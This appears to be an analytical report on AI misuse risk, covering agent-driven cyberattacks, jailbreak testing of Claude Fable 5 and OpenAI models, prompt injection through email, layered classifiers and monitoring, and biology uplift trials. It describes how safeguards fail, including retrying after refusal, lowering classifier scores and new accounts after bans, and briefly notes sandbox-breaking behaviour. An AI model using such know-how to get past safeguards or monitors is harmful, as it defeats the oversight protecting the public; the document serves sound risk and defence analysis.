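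The alert also warns that ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise attack many targets at once. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described to Johnson a case from Argentina in which an attacker picked a healthcare organisation and told an agent to find a way in, without suggesting how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to agents.

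For now, people choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The number of attacks therefore depends on the number of attackers, but each attacker can carry out far more of them. If each hacker goes from attacking two organisations a week to supervising attacks on 40, the number of attacks rises twentyfold even if the number of hackers stays the same.

A second FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), extended the warning on 5 December from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. (An executive order tells the FBI to call AI "super intelligence".) The notice reports campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, but gives no number of incidents. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*,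 adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to attacks involving automated AI tools, but describes their number only as "numerous".

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with about seven a day from April to September. The total since April had reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. The breaches since April exposed about 260 million personal records, more than two for every person in Japan.

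The evidence that attackers used AI in particular cases is fairly good. The FBI draws on its own investigations as well as reports from victims, and ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic it sends. But attackers can change such labels, and some of the other signs the FBI lists, such as rapid bursts of requests, could also come from conventional automated tools.

The evidence that AI caused the overall rise is weaker. The Japanese figures cover every kind of unauthorised access. Nippon.com first states that AI tools power many of the attacks, but later says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI, and it does not count them separately. One break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, which would inflate the October figure. Companies also report breaches when they discover them, so some of the October reports may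 concern older attacks. ARTEX probably does not explain the whole increase, because monthly reports had already passed 200 in July, before the earliest criminal use of the tool that the FBI describes.

Language is a plausible reason why AI would affect Japan in particular. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreign hackers because of the language, and that AI has removed this obstacle. If so, attackers gained many new targets without any increase in their own numbers. But nobody has yet published a comparison of attacks with and without AI that would show how much of the rise in attacks AI caused.

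Not every failure that autumn should be blamed on AI. In November, Microsoft's services, American banks and air traffic all suffered disruptions within a few days of the FBI's first alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them.

In this record, the number of people with a working attack tool predicts harm better than the number of ordinary users, whose growth did not cause the growth in attacks. ARTEX appeared in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. Many of them ran it with models they controlled themselves, so the number of people asking ChatGPT about recipes and homework made little difference to them. Loui said that the safeguards on the older models were easy to overcome, and that an attacker who met a refusal could start a new session and try again.

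The number of users is hard to reduce. The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that were visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. Of these, 90 percent first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and security testers rather than criminals.

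### Attackers who want to kill thousands

A few people can carry out a catastrophic attack. In 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group had money, trained chemists and a desire to kill on a large scale. Very few people have that desire, and there is no obvious reason why more would develop it as more office workers use chatbots to write emails.

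Similarly, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make hackers faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If AI changes what hackers can do more than what they want, the danger depends on how many people with the intent have access to a capable model, and on what the model adds to their abilities.

The number of potential attackers with access to a model can level off while its total number of users keeps growing. Suppose 100 people in the world want to carry out a mass killing of this kind. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about a seventh of the world's population, so if the 100 were typical, about 15 of them would already be using it, and doubling the number of users would add another 15. But people with a plan are more likely than most to be users already, because they have a strong reason to look for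 help and opening a free account takes a few minutes. If 95 of the 100 already have access, doubling the number of users can add at most five more. Further growth in users would then add very little danger, though a better model could still increase it.

This is a strong objection to the simple argument that ten times the users means ten times the risk of a catastrophe. But its strength depends on how many people with the intent already have access, which nobody knows. Some may live where the main chatbots are unavailable, or may never have thought to ask one. As companies build models into phones, search engines and office software, these people will come across them without looking. Intent can also change. Someone who had dismissed an attack as impossible might reconsider once they had a capable assistant, though that effect comes mainly from the model's abilities and could occur even if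 the number of users stayed flat.

Users who mean no harm can also add to the danger by finding jailbreaks. Many people try to get past safeguards out of curiosity or for fun, and some post what they find. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-billion chance per month of discovering a universal jailbreak and publishing it. The chance that at least one person does so in a given month is 11 percent with 120 million users and 70 percent with 1.2 billion. Attackers can use a published jailbreak, so their chance of success can rise even if their number stays the same.

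This is probably the best reason to think that more users increase the risk of a catastrophe. But the company can see a public jailbreak as well as the attacker can, so the danger lasts only until the company fixes the flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret or sells it privately is more worrying. A larger user base will include more such people, although few may have the skills to break a strong safeguard.

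Agents also weaken the objection, because the ceiling applies to people and one person can start hundreds of agents. The number of attempts can therefore keep growing after every potential attacker has access. This matters most for attacks carried out entirely on computers, such as an attempt to shut down a power grid. The hackers of autumn 2026 have already shown how one person can attack many organisations at once. Running more agents helps much less with a biological or chemical weapon, since the attacker still needs materials, equipment and someone to do the laboratory work.

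The number of ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse. One determined person running a few thousand agents could add more to that risk than the next 100 million subscribers.

### More systems to attack

Wider deployment also gives attackers more targets. When a company connects a language model to its email, the model reads messages from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in a message, and the model may follow them as if they had come from the company. It might then forward private files or approve a false invoice. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2023, when far fewer businesses had connected models to anything important.

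An attacker can target businesses that use a model without having an account with the company that made it. The number of potential victims grows with deployment, even if the number of attackers stays the same. Ten attackers and 1,000 businesses with AI assistants make 10,000 possible pairings, and doubling both numbers makes 40,000. In practice, an attacker who works by hand has no time for most of those targets, so the extra businesses add little danger until the attacker can automate the work.

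The damage from each successful attack also depends on what the model is allowed to do. A hidden instruction can make an assistant that only summarises messages produce a misleading summary. If the assistant can also send money, change code or control machinery, the same instruction can do much more harm. A flaw that an attacker plants in the code of a widely used program reaches everyone who installs it.

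In recent attacks on ordinary software, hackers have reached many organisations through one shared supplier. Stanton reports that hackers exploited a weakness in Optimizely, a service for improving websites, and inserted malicious code into the sites of at least 178 organisations. The FBI's November alert describes attackers who used ARTEX to compromise customers of ConnectWise, a cloud backup service, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected customer systems. A language model that thousands of companies use could create a similar risk, since a hidden instruction that works on one company's assistant may work on many others.

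Businesses can limit this danger without waiting for a more robust model. AIAIAI.FYI's *FBI lists 102 IP addresses tied to AI-driven attacks* (2026) recommends that they require a person's approval before AI tools that handle email, invoices or support tickets take sensitive actions. But each approval takes up employee time that most agents are meant to save, so the rule will be hardest to keep in the companies that use agents most.

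### What companies learn from attacks

Wide use also helps defenders. A company with a billion users sees attacks that a small test would miss, and can use them to build the kind of rapid defence that Peng and colleagues proposed. According to Johnson, attackers who use heavy automation to move fast and hit many targets also create a lot of "noise", which security teams can track.

Whether learning keeps up with growth depends on how the company finds and fixes each flaw. Suppose it notices a jailbreak after 1,000 harmful uses and then takes two days to fix it. At 100 uses a day, there are 1,000 uses before the company notices and 200 during the repair, for a total of 1,200. At 1,000 uses a day, the company notices after one day instead of ten, but 2,000 more uses occur during the repair, for a total of 3,000. A tenfold rise in daily misuse thus increases the harm from this jailbreak only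 two and a half times. If the repair took an hour, the rise would make almost no difference.

Learning from misuse attempts works best against common misuse, where the company sees many attempts and no single success is a disaster. It works much less well against attacks that could kill thousands, because attempts are too rare to provide many examples and the lessons from a successful one would come too late to prevent the deaths. The company also learns little from people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because it never sees their requests.

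## How strong are today's safeguards, and what do they cost?

Getting past a model's safeguards can take minutes or days, depending on the model and the kind of harm. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose testers record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that on one model the testers needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. They needed between roughly 30 minutes and five hours on the latest models from different companies.

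Some safeguards have improved quickly. One testing team needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. But the team eventually broke the safeguards of every model it tested.

In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' robustness, though some people had expected models to become harder to trick as they became more capable. Davies credits the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training, which they have concentrated on a few subjects such as biological misuse. A more capable model released without this work is unlikely to be much harder to jailbreak.

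These times are only a rough guide to how long a criminal would need. For AISI's tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI provided access to its safety monitors' reasoning, unreleased prototypes, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack the others separately. Criminals have none of these advantages, but they can keep trying for months.

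### The layers around Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, relies on several safeguards at once. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and is open only to vetted partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

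Fable 5 is trained to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two more layers that screen conversations about cybersecurity. A small detector, or probe, reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. This second classifier uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. It costs more to run than the probe, but it has to read only the small part of the traffic that the probe passes on.

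On most of Anthropic's services, when classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers it instead. At launch this model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells users when the switch happens. The fallback makes false positives less annoying for honest users and limits what an attacker gains from a blocked request.

The classifiers don't always flag misuse immediately. In one test of how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 steps. The test allowed up to 300 steps and measured the model's hacking ability, not anyone's skill at evading the safeguards. An attacker who needs only brief help might get it before the classifiers flag the attempt.

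Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones score above 80. If the company blocks everything above 80, a trick that lowers scores by 20 points gets a request that would have scored 85 through. If it blocks everything above 50, the same trick lowers that request's score to 65, and the classifier still blocks it. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80.

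For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much wider than for any earlier model. The model's cyber classifiers are meant to block work such as writing ransomware or breaking into systems, even when a professional tester might have a good reason to ask for it. Anthropic says the margin also catches a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and sometimes ordinary debugging. The classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no hacking, so their strength is little evidence of how safe the model is overall.

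Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each stop 90 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, compared with one in ten if the same attacks get past every layer.

Developers can add another safeguard by monitoring conversations after the model answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation, including what kind of harm it might involve and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the conversation is already in the computer's memory.

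Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The stronger classifier is also an AI system, so these figures leave out any misuse that both systems missed. A trick that misleads the model about a request might also mislead it when it assesses the conversation. Even so, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

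### What the testers achieved

Before the launch, several groups tried to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic reported these results:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then several steps of some longer attacks |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two narrow ones |
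| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | No universal jailbreak; one browser attack and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |

AISI's result is the hardest to classify because its jailbreak worked for questions in more than one area of hacking, but the testers could not reliably get the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. They warned that the time their testing took did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test. Comparing these two days with the seven hours from 2025 therefore does not show that safeguards had become several times stronger.

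The public bounty is less reassuring than its size suggests. About 98 percent of bounty attempts targeted Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and only the 2,000 private submissions tested Fable 5 itself. The average public attempt took about 36 seconds. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after being blocked. AISI's experts got further on single questions in a few hours than the public did in 1,000 hours, although the bounty required whole tasks.

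Anthropic compared models more directly by having an AI system try to get each one to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back after being blocked. It succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

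SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic denied it was genuine. The safety margin makes such disputes likely. If someone gets the model to do something that the classifiers normally block, the company can reply that the answer was harmless and that it blocked such requests only as a precaution.

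A popular service also faces far more attempts than any bounty. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spent an hour a week trying to break it, they would put in 12,000 hours a week, or 12 times the total for the whole public bounty. Most of those hours would come from amateurs repeating one another's ideas, so they would be much less effective than the same number of hours from AISI. But a safeguard that survives 1,000 hours of testing may still fail in its first week of wide use.

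### Newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a similar level of protection. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions its testers produced a working attack on known software flaws, but they needed a second, less capable model to supply the critical steps. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 questions, both on subjects that also have legitimate uses.

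In Anthropic's automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The results are encouraging, but Anthropic hired the testers, chose which safeguards they could attack, and published the findings.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports progress on cyber jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. If an attacker had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success on each try, ten tries would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore needs its other safeguards, which include classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. These test results do not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

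Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November, are as strong as the previous model's, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). This claim is weaker evidence than a count of hours and failed attacks.

### A million blocked requests a day

Suppose people send a billion requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks about a million harmless requests every day.

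If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 99 percent of those, it stops 99,000 dangerous requests out of a billion a day. It also blocks about a million harmless requests, or about ten for each dangerous one it stops. If schools then add another billion harmless requests a day, the number of dangerous requests stays the same and the classifier still stops 99,000 of them, but it blocks two million harmless requests, or about 20 for each dangerous one.

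Individual users are no worse off, because each harmless request still has a one in 1,000 chance of being blocked, and twice as many people benefit from the service. Growth is therefore a much stronger reason to pay for a more accurate classifier than to loosen the existing one, since the development cost is largely fixed while the number of people it helps keeps rising.

Agents change this calculation because they send so many requests. If an agent needs 1,000 harmless requests to finish a job, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of triggering the classifier, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. When its monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue,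 but in the API the task stops.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average at launch. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request could be low. If 0.1 percent of requests were blocked, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one block. Some of the blocked requests were dangerous, so 5 percent is not a false-positive rate.

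An average also obscures how much the burden differs between users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write poetry may never notice the classifiers, while a biologist ran into them constantly in the first two months. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet reliably identify the dangerous ones. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

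False positives in cybersecurity can also make people less safe. If a classifier stops a programmer from fixing a known flaw, attackers have longer to exploit it. The fallback model may be able to fix it, but it is less capable than the model the programmer chose.

### Reducing the false positives

A company can reduce false positives by raising the threshold for blocking a request, which also makes attacks easier, or by building a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones. A fall in the number of blocked requests could result from either.

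On 7 August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier. In the company's tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks, in which the classifier sends a question to a weaker model, by about 85 percent. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples.

Users could now get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. This suggests that most of the improvement came from better separating harmless questions from risky ones, but "generally" means some protection may have been lost.

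The evidence for cybersecurity is better. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60 percent fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, and the model was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker. These results suggest that the company did not simply weaken the safeguards. However, part of the reduction came from a new policy. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocks the same search in finished programs, which attackers do more often.

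Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests. This figure covers all blocked requests, while the earlier reduction covers only false positives, so multiplying the two gives at best a rough idea of the progress. If both reductions applied to the same requests, 18 percent of the original blocks would remain.

OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Stronger safeguards therefore don't have to block more honest users, at least when a company starts with a crude filter.

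### Managing without robust models

The proposal from the forum debate of 2023 and 2024 would rely much less on the model itself. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes how a company could do this with models no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 and others of that time.

For biological weapons, the company would first remove the most dangerous biology from the training data of its main model. It would offer a second model with this knowledge to users who had shown a passport, at perhaps five times the price. Several AI monitors would screen the requests, each checking different parts of the conversation, so that one trick would be less likely to get past them all. Experts would read the most suspicious conversations, and the company would ban offenders and report them to the police. Before relying on the system, it would ask specialists in biology and AI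 to try to send about 50 dangerous requests without getting caught.

Handling biology requests in a separate service makes human review affordable. If monitors send 0.1 percent of a billion daily requests to reviewers, that is a million requests a day. If each reviewer can read 500 a day, the work takes 2,000 reviewers. At the same rates, a biology service with a million requests a day would need only two.

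The plan for cybercrime is looser, because one hacking request usually does less damage. Redwood Research suggests that a company aiming to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 criminal requests, which works out at $1,000 of damage per request. Agents can easily reach that limit. If an agent needs 500 requests per attack, 200 attacks would use up all 100,000 requests.

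Companies have since adopted much of this approach, though they have also made their models harder to jailbreak. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved organisations reduced safeguards for work on systems they are authorised to protect. Vetting helps reduce both misuse and false positives, because the company no longer has to guess from a single request whether a user is a defender or an attacker. But an attacker may steal an approved user's account, and honest users have to wait for approval.

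Anthropic says it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before people use them at scale. On this view, a robust model gives monitors time to detect an attack. An attacker who fails for five days before succeeding leaves far more evidence than one who succeeds in ten minutes.

Bans are much weaker if an attacker can open another account. The proposal assumed that catching an attacker once would be enough. If a monitor catches 5 percent of dangerous requests and the company bans each account immediately, an attacker who can always open another would get about 95 of every 100 dangerous requests through and lose about five accounts. The first ban could end the project if the service reliably checks identity, but it may delay the attacker by a few minutes if the service is free and asks only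 for an email address.

Identity checks and monitoring also reduce everyone's privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to find attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs each time an employee views the data and does not train models on it. Some customers still object to this storage or cannot legally accept it. ITPro reports that Anthropic plans a system for them that keeps the data in storage they control, though this may slow investigations of attacks. Redwood Research acknowledged that privacy concerns might prevent close monitoring of a company's main service, and proposed telling users plainly that their conversations with powerful models are not private.

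The plan also gives less protection against attacks that need only a little help. If ten good answers are enough, a monitor that catches 5 percent of requests misses all ten 60 percent of the time. Redwood Research thought so few answers would probably not help much with a biological weapon, but recognised that the whole argument might depend on this. Models have become far more capable since then, and a single request can now start an agent that works for hours.

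Speed causes a similar problem. Some of the ARTEX hackers broke in within three hours. If a reviewer reads the flagged conversation the next morning, a ban comes too late to stop that attack, though it can prevent another. A company needs automatic blocking to stop fast attacks, and this works only if the classifiers are hard to fool.

Quick patching has the same limit, although it worked well in a 2024 experiment by Peng and colleagues. One example of each type of attack was enough to stop most later ones. The best method had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each type of attack and then retrained the classifier on them. Increasing the number of imitations helped much more than using a more capable model to write them. The retraining barely increased refusals of harmless requests.

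OpenAI and Anthropic now both use versions of this idea. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and Anthropic is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. But patches to a real product can have worse side effects than the experiment suggested. During Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked one reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

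## How much does a jailbroken model add to what an attacker could already do?

Sceptics argue that a jailbreak gives an attacker very little, because most of the dangerous information is already available in libraries, journals and search results. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot doesn't supply. And very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. If all of this is right, the fourth premise fails for the worst harms, however many people use the models.

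Researchers can test much of this case by giving some people a model, giving others only the internet, and comparing the results. Several of these trials used models with some or all safeguards removed, so they show what an attacker could gain from a model that never refuses. A jailbreak adds less than that, because a model with its safeguards intact already helps with any step that looks harmless.

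### The early trials

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible agents and outlined ways to obtain them. No comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots added.

Two trials in early 2024 did have comparison groups. In one, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had 36 people plan biological attacks in teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models had their normal safeguards, and their refusals hindered the teams using them.

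OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, giving half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and of the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. For a while, sceptics could fairly say that nobody had shown a model to be more useful than a search engine, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

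### Novices at a desk

On written tasks, people who can use a language model now do better than people who have only public information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

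The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. There were also few participants. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice problems, switching between working with models and without them, while 47 others with programming experience typically did one computer task each. Some participants had tested language models before and may have used them better than most novices would.

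Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were failing to get or recognise some of the right answers. Safeguards were a smaller obstacle, since about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses. A jailbreak would have added little for them, because the models were already answering. It may add more with later models that have stricter biology safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.

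### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest test of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

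Over eight weeks, the participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or instructions, and the virus was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent).

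The models did help with parts of the work. About 69 percent of people with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

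Only nine people in the whole trial completed the three central tasks, so the trial could have missed a large effect by chance. The 95 percent interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If models had raised the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase. For a rise to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent.

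The trial is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The researchers planned it on the assumption that about 40 percent of people with models would succeed. Only four of the 77 did, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13 percent. But an effect too small to detect among 153 people can still matter in a larger population. If models double each attacker's chance of success, they double the expected number of successful attackers.

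Smaller trials rule out even less. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein fragment. Those with an AI model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. In a trial with five people in each group, even three successes with a model and none without it would not be a statistically significant difference.

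### Why a better plan may not produce a virus

Novices who used OpenAI's o3 and similar models in the laboratory trial failed at the laboratory work, even though o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of its researchers helped to run the trial.

Part of the explanation is that a written test usually adds up the marks for each step, while a laboratory procedure fails if any essential step fails. Suppose a procedure has ten essential steps, and a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting each of the first nine right and a 5 percent chance on the tenth, which requires manual skill. A model raises the chance of success on each of the first nine to 90 percent but doesn't help with the tenth. The average score per step rises from about 46 percent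 to 82 percent, and the chance of completing the whole procedure rises from about one in 10,000 to 2 percent.

That is nearly a 200-fold increase, but 77 people with the model would produce only one or two successes, so a trial of that size could easily miss it. A sceptic can also point out that 98 percent of the people with the model still fail. But if thousands of people tried, the model would raise the number of successes from almost none to dozens.

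Novices also have trouble using good advice. They may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to one, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it.

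### How hard is the hands-on part?

Many sceptics regard tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and rarely write down, as the main barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term lumps together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, in weeks without supervision. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

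The laboratory trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow human cells in eight weeks, far more than the researchers had expected. But Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the basic skills. That is harder to accept, because more than 90 percent of both groups in the same trial failed to complete the three central tasks.

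Some of those failures were unrelated to manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the obstacle.

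But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, about twice the rate among all 56. The models had often given bad advice, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

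If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The 25 would still have had to grow the cells and produce the virus. Even so, the trial is weaker evidence for a lasting barrier than it first appeared, because better models can avoid giving bad advice.

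### Trained biologists and the problem of materials

Anthropic has run its own trials with people who already know biology. In April 2026 it published one in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

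The twelve people who used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals averaged 4.3 critical failures, while ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people with only the internet. Results from such small groups are noisy. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though it had four days instead of three to fit in the 16 hours.

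Even the best protocol had two critical failures. Two are enough to make a protocol fail, but someone skilled enough to find them would have less to fix than in a protocol with seven. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts too.

By June, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 with teams of people. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with a specialist in language models to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and Anthropic reports that each team finished in 16 hours. This time saving is the best answer to the claim that public information makes models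 redundant, because published papers are of limited use to an attacker who needs months to find and combine them. However, the saving is based on the graders' estimate, since no team worked without the model.

In a second exercise, five teams of three non-experts planned a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The model helped most with delivering and spreading the agent and least with acquiring and producing it.

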